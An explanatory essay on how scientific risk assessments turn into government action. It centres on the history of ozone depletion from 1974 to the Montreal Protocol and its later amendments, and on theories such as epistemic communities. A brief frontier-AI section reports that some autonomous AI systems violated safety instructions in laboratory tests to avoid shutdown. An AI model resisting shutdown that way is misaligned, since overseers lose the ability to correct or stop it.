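# When scientific risk assessments lead governments to act: ozone, other environmental hazards and frontier AI

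## From a risk finding to a government decision

Governments act on some scientific warnings about hazards to health, safety and the environment far sooner than on others. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a treaty to cut CFCs in 1987, and it worked. The science of climate change is also strong, and governments have had a standing expert panel on it since 1988, yet the world emits far more carbon dioxide now than it did then.

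### Hazard, risk and risk assessment

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A barrel of solvent is the same hazard in a locked shed as it is leaking beside a school, but the risk is very different. Official usage can be looser. In 2006 the US Office of Management and Budget drafted standards for federal risk assessments without defining risk. A review committee objected in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment Definition and Goals* (2007) that the draft seemed to treat risk mainly as probability. An official who treats risk that way will give an unlikely catastrophe low priority.

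A risk assessment is an organised expert judgement, for decision-makers, of what is known about a hazard, its likelihood and its effects. The standard four-step method comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, whose committee was thinking mainly of cancer-causing chemicals. For arsenic in drinking water, assessors would first ask whether arsenic can cause cancer (hazard identification). They would then estimate how many extra cancers follow from a given dose (dose-response assessment) and how much arsenic people swallow (exposure assessment). Finally, they would combine these estimates into an expected number of cases and describe how uncertain that number is (risk characterisation).

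Estimates of risk are often very uncertain. The largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 per cent. Regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. To estimate these smaller risks, assessors extend a curve below the tested doses, but several curves that fit the animal data about equally well give very different answers there. Chemical regulators have always had to make decisions before this uncertainty was resolved.

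The Red Book also separated risk assessment from risk management, the choice among possible responses. Managers weigh cost, engineering and politics, and they have to make value judgements about how much risk is acceptable. The separation matters because outsiders will trust neither the assessment nor the rule if they suspect that the rule's expected economic or political consequences influenced how assessors read the evidence. The National Research Council added in 2007 that assessors and managers should still talk constantly.

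A well-run assessment does not tell officials what to do, but it can still be more or less useful to them. A finding is actionable when it identifies what an authority with the power to act could do, to whom, and by what measure. Assessors can meet that test without recommending anything. For example, an estimate of how many cancers a town would avoid by halving the arsenic in its water gives officials a specific option to consider and leaves the decision to them.

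### What an official needs before acting

To turn a finding into a rule, a regulator needs to identify a harm within its mandate, the cause of that harm, a party to regulate, and a quantity to limit. It also needs the legal power to act, an affordable remedy, and a way to check compliance.

American drinking-water law contains a version of this list. Before regulating a contaminant, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must consider whether it may harm health and whether it occurs, or probably will, in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to matter. The last criterion in the U.S. Code is whether, in the sole judgement of the agency's head, regulation offers a "meaningful opportunity for health risk reduction". If the EPA goes ahead, it sets a maximum level for the contaminant. When water systems cannot feasibly measure the contaminant, the EPA prescribes a treatment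 technique instead (U.S. Code, 2021). Cost also affects the limits, which the EPA sets as close to the health goal as is feasible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)*.

Suppose a laboratory finds the same excess of arsenic in two samples, one from a town's water supply and the other from a well that a family dug on its own land.

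| What an official needs | The town's supply | The family's well |
|---|---|---|
| A harm within the mandate | Illness from public drinking water | The same illness, outside the federal act |
| A cause | Arsenic | Arsenic |
| A party to regulate | The water utility | The family that drinks the water |
| A quantity to limit | Micrograms of arsenic per litre | Micrograms of arsenic per litre |
| A legal power | The Safe Drinking Water Act | None at federal level, and little in most states |
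| A remedy at bearable cost | A treatment plant, with all customers sharing the bill | A filter or a new well, at the family's expense |
| A way to check compliance | Routine tests and reports to regulators | Whatever tests the family orders |

The finding is equally true in both cases, but it triggers a legal duty only in the town, because federal rules apply only to systems that serve at least 25 people or 15 connections. EPA's *Should I Be Concerned?* explains this threshold to well owners. Below it, owners are responsible for the safety of their water, according to EPA's *Private Drinking Water Wells*. More than 43 million people, about 15 per cent of the US population, rely on private wells, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS).

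A better measurement would not help the family much, because toxicologists have already identified the cause and the quantity. The family needs a legislature willing to regulate households, or someone willing to pay for filters. The options also depend on where the contaminant came from. If the arsenic seeped out of natural rock, there is no polluter to pursue. If the laboratory had found dry-cleaning solvent instead, an official might have been able to pursue a business, perhaps under a different law.

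### The linear model

Much public argument about science and policy ignores all but the first part of that list. In the linear model, scientists first settle the facts and policy follows from them. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, identifies three assumptions behind this model: that knowledge is unambiguous, that people can apply it more or less directly, and that the results are useful or desirable for society. Anyone who accepts all three will attribute inaction to some barrier, such as ignorance, vested interests or missing data, and try to remove it.

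Public Radio East's *Are Scientists Naive About Politics* (2013) quotes a sharper formulation by Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar of science policy, in which political consensus requires agreement on the science, and action comes only after political consensus. Pielke found an example on an EPA web page, according to which research reduces uncertainty, understanding grows, and assumptions about how to address environmental problems change accordingly.

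People start from the linear model partly because finding out before acting is good sense in ordinary life. The model also suits almost everyone in a dispute. Grundmann observes that politicians would rather share responsibility for big contested decisions with experts than take it alone, while many scientists are content to act as the final arbiters. Both sides of the climate dispute used the model. Supporters of emission cuts could say that the science required them, and opponents could say that the science was not yet good enough. The National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* says that people in environmental disputes commonly argue about facts when they really differ over how to weigh costs, benefits and risks.

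Some decisions fit the model. According to a review in The New Atlantis, Pielke accepts that science can identify the best policy when there are few options and people broadly agree on the underlying values. A burst sewer leaking into a reservoir would be such a case. Critics doubt that the model applies to many other decisions, because governments have sometimes acted before scientists agreed and sometimes done little long after they did.

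### Three outcomes that people confuse

An assessment can succeed in three ways, each of which can happen without the next. It can put a hazard on the agenda, so that ministers discuss it and officials have to take a position. It can contribute to the adoption of a rule. It can also help to reduce the harm itself.

Judgements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an expert panel set up in 1988, depend on which effects are considered. INGSA (2023), an international network concerned with scientific advice to governments, credits the IPCC with helping to cement climate change in international policy agendas, and notes that its success prompted governments to set up a similar body for biodiversity in 2012. Grundmann, writing some years before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, called bodies like the IPCC "remarkably ineffective" in their political outcomes, and pointed to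 weak targets and to large polluters that had not ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. The two judgements are compatible because INGSA is describing the policy agenda, while Grundmann is describing rules and emissions.

Forest policy stalled at an earlier stage. Governments agreed that the rate of forest degradation was unsustainable and negotiated about it in several international bodies, but in 2000 they settled for a United Nations forum with no binding powers. Meanwhile, private certification schemes spread to roughly a tenth of the world's forest cover, and Grundmann cites a claim that they played a major part in slowing forest loss between 2000 and 2005. If that claim is right, private action reduced some of the harm without an international rule. Conversely, a government can pass a rule that doesn't reduce harm, because it fails to enforce the rule or sets a limit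 that changes nothing.

### Five explanations and few cases

Scholars have proposed several explanations for why some assessments lead to rules and others do not.

- Some credit an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy aims and have the ear of governments; *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* traces both this idea and the complaint that it neglects power.
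- Others hold that each government compares what the harm and the remedy would cost its own country, and acts when the comparison favours action.
- A third view is that governments act on legible hazards, those that officials can recognise, count, attribute to someone and monitor with the means they have.
- On another account governments move after a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a hazard and can open a chance for policy change.
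- The last explanation gives most weight to substitutes, meaning products, processes or practices that deliver most of the benefit of the hazardous one at bearable cost.

Comparing ozone with climate change cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the two cases differ in cost, in the availability of substitutes and in how many parties a regulator has to deal with, all at once. The National Academies point out that solving the ozone problem mainly meant finding another coolant for refrigerators and another way to make foam, which concerned a few industries, whereas a response to climate change such as a switch to nuclear power could affect the whole public.

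More cases help, but there are too few to cover every combination of conditions. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, even ignoring differences of degree, and international regulation has not produced a clear example of each. The cases also influence one another. The architects of the IPCC concluded from the ozone negotiations that governments need one authoritative assessment, while opponents of carbon limits concluded that they should insist on proof first. The conditions affect one another too. A company that expects a ban has a reason to look for a substitute, so a substitute that is ready when the ban arrives may be a result of the politics rather than a cause.

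A handful of cases can refute strong claims. One government that acted without scientific agreement shows that agreement is not necessary for action, and one that did nothing despite agreement shows that it is not sufficient. Claims about which condition usually matters most are much harder to test, especially when the hazard is new. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared artificial intelligence with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that none of them offers a perfect model for governing it.

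### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build, mostly in the United States and China. Expert assessments warn governments of several risks. Criminals or hostile states could use the models for cyberattacks. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. The models could also help novices develop biological weapons. Several companies could not rule this out when they tested new models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers could lose control of highly autonomous systems, some of which have already violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. AI could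 also disrupt the economy by displacing workers, though early employment data from the United States and Denmark conflict. Both reports describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments risk making unnecessary or wrong rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for clear evidence.

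## How ozone depletion became a treaty, 1974 to 1992

Advocates of all five explanations cite the ozone treaty, and several of their arguments depend on which findings came before which decisions. When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether ozone had declined over most of the world and what had caused the hole over Antarctica.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

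Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Nearly 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. If all the ozone overhead came down to sea level as pure gas, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, or 300 Dobson units. Yet it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, quotes an estimate that a 1 per cent loss of ozone lets in about 2 per cent more damaging ultraviolet, which raises the rate of skin cancer by about 4 per cent.

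Sunlight constantly makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules. Natural reactions destroy ozone at about the same rate, so the total stays roughly steady unless something speeds up the destruction.

CFCs can reach the stratosphere because they are stable. Manufacturers valued them because they do not burn, poison people or corrode metal. Rain washes many pollutants out of the lower atmosphere within about a week, but CFCs barely dissolve in water and react with almost nothing there. Sunlight near the ground cannot break them up either, because oxygen and ozone higher up absorb the wavelengths that could. CFCs therefore last for decades, long enough for air currents to carry them up.

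Above about 20 kilometres they meet much harsher ultraviolet light, which knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule. For CFC-11, once a common spray-can propellant, the reaction is:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and leave the chlorine free again:

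Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The chlorine is a catalyst, so it comes out unchanged and can repeat the cycle many times. Daniel Albritton writes in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that one chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, while IISD says more than 100,000.

Other gases interrupt the cycle. A chlorine atom that meets methane forms hydrogen chloride, and chlorine monoxide that meets nitrogen dioxide forms chlorine nitrate. Neither compound attacks ozone, but they hold the chlorine only temporarily. Hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of the water molecule, can free it from hydrogen chloride. To predict how much ozone would disappear, chemists had to work out how much of the time chlorine is free, which depends on the speeds of dozens of reactions, some very hard to measure in a laboratory.

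### The 1974 warning and the spray-can ban

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis in *Nature* in June 1974. They found no natural process that removed CFCs quickly from the lower atmosphere, and calculated what would happen when the gases reached the stratosphere. They had not observed any loss of ozone. They estimated that the two main CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that, at constant emissions, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s.

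Two of their remarks became important later. They said that because CFCs take so long to rise, any effect on ozone would keep growing for some time after people noticed it, even if emissions fell. They also admitted that chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, and those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic hole.

Andersen, Rockström and colleagues recount in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that the two chemists also called for a boycott of aerosol products containing CFCs. Spray cans were then the largest use of the gases and among the easiest to give up. Congress held hearings in 1974 but did not act on either of two bills. American consumers acted faster, buying fewer aerosols and writing to Congress in large numbers. Oregon banned the sale of spray cans containing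 CFCs, and New York required a warning label. Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator on ozone, says that the domestic market for CFC sprays had collapsed before any government regulation.

On 13 May 1977 the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration proposed matching federal bans on CFC propellants under two laws, because neither agency had authority over every product. The EPA's rule took effect on 15 October 1978, and the Food and Drug Administration's stopped manufacturers from using the propellants in food, drugs and cosmetics after 15 December. Both rules exempted uses that officials judged essential. Rabin writes in *Ozone Depletion Revisited* that the government relied heavily on the National Academy of Sciences to validate the theory and assess the harm to living things.

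Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden also banned CFC propellants. The European Economic Community cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1976 level and agreed not to add production capacity. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1976, but makers of foam, refrigerators and air conditioners kept buying more. Nangle reports that by 1986 production had nearly returned to its 1974 peak.

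### The Academy's estimates rise and then fall

The National Academy of Sciences issued four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued. They ran as follows:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 per cent |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported the first two figures, and the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* gives the others. The Academy expected half of the loss it predicted in 1979 to occur within 30 years. A British government report from about the same time said that scientists understood too little for such estimates to mean much. An expert committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) considered new reports from both countries and settled on an estimate of about 15 per cent.

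The estimates changed because chemists kept remeasuring reactions in the laboratory. *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, Ralph Cicerone's appendix to the Academy's 1982 report, lists the changes since 1979. Several reactions that consume hydroxyl proved faster than chemists had thought. With less hydroxyl below 30 kilometres, less chlorine escapes from hydrogen chloride, so the models had less chlorine monoxide there and less ozone loss. The calculated depletion dropped to about 6 per cent. Cicerone expected the figure to keep rising and falling, and warned that the remaining errors could change it in either direction.

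The basic hypothesis was much better supported than the headline estimate of total ozone loss. Cicerone wrote that field measurements had confirmed every element of the hypothesis, and that there was no serious doubt that chlorine would attack ozone strongly at about 40 kilometres. Effects at lower altitudes were harder to predict, because chemistry and air movements interact there and extra ozone might form as the layer above thinned. A model could therefore show a large loss at one height and only a small change in the total.

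American policy stalled in these years. In October 1980 the EPA announced a plan to freeze emissions from the remaining uses of CFCs. The agency never completed the rule, and in 1983 it told Congress that the science had significant gaps and that it had no immediate plans to regulate further. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1984. In the settlement, the EPA agreed to propose regulations or justify doing nothing by May 1987, a deadline later extended to December. The Academy's estimates of depletion had been falling, but scientists at a meeting in Munich in June 1984 presented calculations in which doubling CFCs multiplied the depletion by four to six.

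### The Vienna Convention

International work on the problem had begun in 1977, when UNEP adopted a plan for research and monitoring. In 1981 UNEP decided to draft a treaty. Governments then argued for years over whether to attach a binding supplementary agreement, called a protocol, that would ban non-essential aerosols worldwide. They could not agree, and in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention without any limits on CFCs.

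The convention committed its members to cooperate on research, share information and continue discussions. A resolution passed with it called for an economic workshop and further negotiations that would lead to a diplomatic conference. When the diplomats signed, the Academy's most recent estimate of eventual ozone loss was its lowest to date, and nobody had yet published the measurements from Halley Bay.

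### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the late 1950s. Its instrument, a Dobson spectrophotometer, compares the strength of sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs more strongly. The October average fell from about 300 Dobson units in the early years to about 200 by 1984. Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the records, at first thought the decline was "something that was perhaps peculiar to Antarctica", as he recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. His head of department, Joe Farman, insisted on publishing the finding in *Nature*.

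In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, which compared their readings with the models of the day. Those models suggested that total ozone would change little for at least a decade. They represented the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° north, and scientists often applied the results to the whole globe. The losses at Halley were already far larger than any in the models. Farman and his co-authors blamed chlorine from CFCs, but they had measured only ozone, so the cause was a conjecture.

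Shigeru Chubachi had already reported unusually low ozone readings from Japan's Syowa station in 1984. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) records a value of about 200 units there in October 1982, and notes that scientists recognised its significance only later. Weather or a faulty instrument could have explained one season of low readings at a single station, but Halley had almost three decades of readings, which showed a steady decline from the late 1970s.

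A NASA satellite, Nimbus 7, had been passing over the hole since 1978. Its processing software marked any value below 180 units as a probable error but kept it, contrary to a popular story that the computer threw the low readings away. In 1984, NASA scientists noticed a cluster of these flags over Antarctica and compared the flagged readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported normal ozone. The station's figures were wrong, and checking against them delayed the team, so Farman published first. By August 1985, NASA had produced satellite maps that confirmed the loss and showed that it covered the whole Antarctic region. Writers at RealClimate, a climate scientists' blog, argue that the result was far more powerful because it appeared in independent records.

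Benedick says that the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding Britain's Antarctic researchers in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association funded them instead. It did not want controls either, but its members needed a definite answer so that they could plan.

### What the negotiators heard

The assessment that governments used began before the ozone hole became public knowledge. NASA, WMO, UNEP and several other agencies organised it in 1984, around 200 scientists contributed, and it came out in three volumes as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. Albritton, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, says that policymakers valued it because it was authoritative, drew on scientists from several countries, and covered the effects of CFCs on climate as well as ozone. The chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, *Model Predictions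 of Ozone Changes*, presented model results for various future emissions. Nangle gives the assessment's range as 4.9 to 9.4 per cent and describes it as a loss that might already have occurred, but the range fits the models better as a prediction, which is how the headline in Nangle's footnote describes it.

Talks on a protocol resumed in December 1986. The United States wanted an immediate freeze, followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, and its officials had an economic analysis in which the benefits far exceeded the costs. Canada and the Nordic countries took a similar position. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union did not support long-term cuts.

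According to Albritton's account, scientists gave the negotiators projections for different levels of emissions. If CFC emissions grew by 3 per cent a year, the world would lose about 10 per cent of its ozone in less than 75 years. A freeze would hold the average loss over the same period to about 2 per cent at most. Even with a freeze, though, the models projected greater losses farther from the equator, rising from less than 1 per cent at the equator to 4 per cent at 40° north and 7 per cent at 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo. The losses at higher latitudes were well outside natural variation, so a freeze would not be enough to protect people there. Scientists also explained that a modest early cut would do more good in the long run than a drastic later one, because the chemicals last about a century.

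All these figures were based on the assumption that carbon dioxide and methane would keep increasing. Both gases partly offset the effect of chlorine on ozone, so without that increase the losses would have been considerably larger.

Measurements of ozone itself were much less helpful. Ground stations that estimated ozone by height had recorded a decline of about 7.5 per cent above 30 kilometres, mostly after 1980, and a satellite instrument had recorded a 13 per cent decline above the same height at high latitudes. One group of scientists thought these figures broadly confirmed the theory. Another objected that dust from the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón had distorted the ground readings, that the satellite sensor was drifting, and that six or seven years was too short to show a trend. The second group had more trust in the standard ground network, whose readings had fallen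 by about 4 per cent in the 1980s after rising in the 1960s.

Albritton says that because scientists had not reached a consensus, nobody put either the trend data or the Antarctic hole "on the table as a rationale for the protocol". Every delegate knew about the hole, but the formal scientific case was based on theory and projections of future loss.

### The flights from Punta Arenas

By 1987 scientists had three rival explanations for the ozone hole. Some chemists blamed chlorine. Some meteorologists thought the circulation had changed, so that air poor in ozone was rising from below. A third group thought a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which had sunk and destroyed ozone. A 1986 expedition to McMurdo Station, led by the American chemist Susan Solomon, had found abnormal chlorine chemistry, but its instruments were on the ground and could not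 establish which explanation was right.

NASA organised a campaign to take measurements inside the hole. From mid-August to late September 1987, about 150 scientists and support staff worked from Punta Arenas in southern Chile with two aircraft. A DC-8 airliner carried instruments beneath the ozone layer. An ER-2, the research version of the U-2 spy plane, flew inside the layer at about 18 kilometres. It carried one pilot and automatic instruments, including one that James Anderson's group at Harvard had built to measure chlorine monoxide.

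The rival explanations predicted different measurements. Rising air would bring up gases that are common near the ground, and the solar explanation required a lot of nitrogen oxide. If chlorine was responsible, chlorine monoxide should be abundant wherever ozone was disappearing.

The ER-2 flew south from Chile into the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that isolates the air over Antarctica in winter. On 23 August its instruments measured high chlorine monoxide inside the vortex, but ozone there was still close to normal. On a similar flight on 16 September, chlorine monoxide rose steeply to about one part per billion as the aircraft entered the vortex, and ozone fell by more than half. When plotted, the two measurements were close to mirror images, even in their small bumps and dips.

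A single flight of that kind would have shown only that the air inside the vortex differed from the air outside in two ways. It was much stronger evidence that chlorine monoxide appeared first, then the sun returned, and within weeks ozone had vanished from the same air. Researchers on the flights also found very little nitrogen oxide, contrary to the solar explanation, and no sign of the upward flow that the meteorological explanation required. Weather still matters, because the hole depends on the extreme cold inside the vortex.

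Molina and Rowland's remark about particles explains why the models had missed all this. In the dark Antarctic winter the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two storage compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, and the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again. When sunlight returns in spring it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and these attack ozone. So much chlorine monoxide builds up that its molecules react with one another, in a cycle that does not need loose oxygen atoms:

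ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The flight of 16 September took place on the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so the negotiators could not have used its results. NASA released preliminary findings on 30 September, and Benedick dates the proof that CFCs were responsible to March 1988.

### The Montreal Protocol's first terms

More than 50 countries took part in the Montreal conference. In *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) count 24 countries and the European Economic Community as the initial parties. The signatories made about two-thirds of the world's CFCs.

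The Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. It limited both production and consumption, counted in tonnes weighted by each chemical's power to destroy ozone. For CFCs, an industrial country had to

- return to its 1986 level from July 1989,
- go down to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, and
- go down to 50 per cent from July 1998.

Halon use was to stay at its 1986 level from 1992. Albritton lists the CFC steps under 1990, 1994 and 1999, the years when each step's first twelve-month period ended. Under certain conditions, some countries could add the output of factories already under construction to their baseline. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay every step by ten years.

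The Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, an industrial country's exports to non-parties would count as its own consumption and use up its domestic allowance. The parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of them from non-parties. They would then consider whether they could do the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards.

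The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its terms allowed. This required the Vienna Convention to be in force and at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, to have ratified the treaty. The consumption requirement meant that small users could not bring the treaty into force alone, and that no large producer had to make cuts while most of its rivals did not have to.

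According to Albritton, most of the scientists who had advised the negotiators thought the limits matched the science well. The parties agreed to review the terms in 1990 and regularly after that, on the advice of expert panels. They also agreed that they could tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification.

### From halving CFCs to ending them

According to Nangle, the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on 14 March 1988. The Ozone Trends Panel reported the next day. More than 100 scientists had spent over a year reanalysing the conflicting records that had divided their colleagues before Montreal. They found that the satellite instrument had indeed drifted and exaggerated the loss, but that a real decline remained after they corrected for this and allowed for natural cycles. Ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent from 1969 to 1986, and by more in winter, between 30°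 and 64° north, a band that includes most of the United States and Europe. The panel also concluded that chlorine from CFCs was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

In 1989 the Montreal Protocol Scientific Assessment Panel produced the first assessment under the treaty's review provisions. The limits agreed in Montreal now looked too weak, because halving CFC production would still leave chlorine accumulating in the atmosphere. The panel concluded that countries would have to eliminate CFCs, halons and two chlorinated solvents to bring the Antarctic ozone layer back towards its natural state.

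Governments largely accepted this in London in June 1990. Industrial countries agreed to end production of CFCs and most uses of halons by 2000. They also added the two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and ten more CFCs to the list of controlled substances.

The London agreement also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries would pay the extra costs that developing countries incurred in giving up the chemicals. An executive committee with equal numbers from industrial and developing countries controlled the spending. China and India had stayed out of the Protocol, and both expected to need far more refrigerators. The Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

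The next assessment, in 1991, found that ozone over the middle latitudes was falling in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun, as well as in winter. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments brought forward the deadlines for ending production in industrial countries, to January 1994 for halons and January 1996 for CFCs. They also made the Multilateral Fund permanent. According to IISD, they added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many companies had adopted as a less harmful replacement for CFCs, to the list of controlled chemicals. Later meetings kept tightening the controls, and the list eventually grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

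| Date | What scientists knew | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone; no measured loss | |
| 1976 | Academy estimates 7.5 per cent eventual loss | |
| October–December 1978 | | US bans on most CFC aerosols take effect |
| 1979 | Academy estimate rises to 16.5 per cent | |
| October 1980 | | EPA proposes a freeze on other uses, which it never completes |
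| March 1982 | Academy estimate falls to 5–9 per cent | |
| February 1984 | Academy estimate falls to 2–4 per cent | |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues publish the loss at Halley Bay; cause unproven | |
| 1986 | WMO and NASA publish the assessment dated 1985 | Talks on a protocol resume in December |
| 16 September 1987 | ER-2 records opposed chlorine monoxide and ozone readings; results not yet public | Montreal Protocol: CFCs to fall by half |
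| 30 September 1987 | NASA releases preliminary findings from the flights | |
| March 1988 | Trends Panel finds losses over the northern hemisphere and attributes the hole mainly to CFCs | United States ratifies, one day before the panel reports |
| January 1989 | | Protocol enters into force |
| June 1990 | 1989 assessment has shown that halving CFCs is not enough | London: CFCs to end by 2000; Multilateral Fund |
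| November 1992 | 1991 assessment has found spring and summer losses at middle latitudes | Copenhagen: CFCs to end by 1996; HCFCs and methyl bromide added |

### Recovery so far

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. IISD quotes a 2019 WMO estimate that ozone would recover over most of the northern hemisphere by the 2030s, over the southern hemisphere in the 2050s and over Antarctica later in the century. In its 2022 assessment, the Protocol's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to the treaty. A hole still opens over Antarctica each spring, and its size varies from year to year with the weather.

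The health benefits arrive before the ozone layer fully recovers, because they come from preventing further ozone loss. Canan and colleagues report that in 2014 the panel estimated the Protocol would be preventing 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. After 2050, ozone levels depend increasingly on other gases. More carbon dioxide and methane would tend to raise them, while nitrous oxide, much of it from farming, would lower them. Old refrigerators and other equipment still contain large quantities of the banned chemicals, which will escape unless someone collects and destroys them.

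## The view that expert agreement moves governments

Atmospheric scientists supplied facts for the ozone treaty, but they also framed the problem for diplomats early on and proposed specific policies, according to Haas (1992) in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on networks of experts. Governments eventually adopted much of what the scientists had recommended.

Peter Haas, a political scientist, argues that officials often don't know their country's interests on technical matters, whereas theorists of international relations often assume that a state knows its interests and pursues them as far as its power allows. A trade minister in 1980, for example, could not have said whether a ban on CFCs would help or hurt the country without first accepting someone's account of what CFCs do to the stratosphere. Whoever supplies that account helps decide what the minister will regard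 as the national interest.

This is a stronger claim than the linear model, in which governments' aims are already fixed when the facts reach them. It also assumes less about science, because Haas requires only that the experts agree with one another and persuade officials, not that they be right.

### What an epistemic community shares

Haas calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members may come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they have four things in common:

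- values that give them a reason to act, such as the belief that countries should not poison a sea they share;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would work;
- standards for judging evidence in their field;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practical problems to which they apply their skills because they think people will be better off.

Economists as a profession share methods but no single policy aim, so they are not an epistemic community, although a group such as the Keynesians can be one. Campaigners share an aim but may disagree about causes. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. The article mentions atmospheric scientists who worked for companies and kept to their scientific conclusions against their employers'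 immediate economic interests.

Officials turn to these experts when they are unsure what to do, often only after a crisis has shown them that their usual methods don't work. The experts explain what is causing the problem, the probable effects of each option, and who would gain or lose. They may then draft the policy. They also narrow the choice, because officials are less likely to pursue an option that their advisers have called unworkable.

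Experts' influence lasts longer once they hold posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where they can give advice without waiting to be asked. When members of one network advise several governments, those governments hear the same diagnosis and tend to reach similar positions. A government that has accepted the diagnosis may then press other governments to accept it.

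Some officials consult experts to gain support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails, and some use uncertain estimates to justify waiting. Haas thinks that experts brought in for such reasons can still move policy towards goals the officials never had in mind.

Agreement among experts does not always lead to cooperation. In an example Haas gives, experts on international commodity trade came to agree that joint arrangements would not produce joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. Haas also concedes that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what experts can achieve.

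### The Mediterranean plan

Haas's most fully developed case, in *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), is the Mediterranean Action Plan, which sixteen coastal countries agreed on under UNEP in 1975 to clean up their polluted sea. They followed it with the Barcelona Convention and a series of protocols, listed in Costa's *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean*, on matters from dumping by ships to hazardous waste. The sixteen included Greece and Turkey, as well as Israel and several Arab states, which had little other reason to cooperate.

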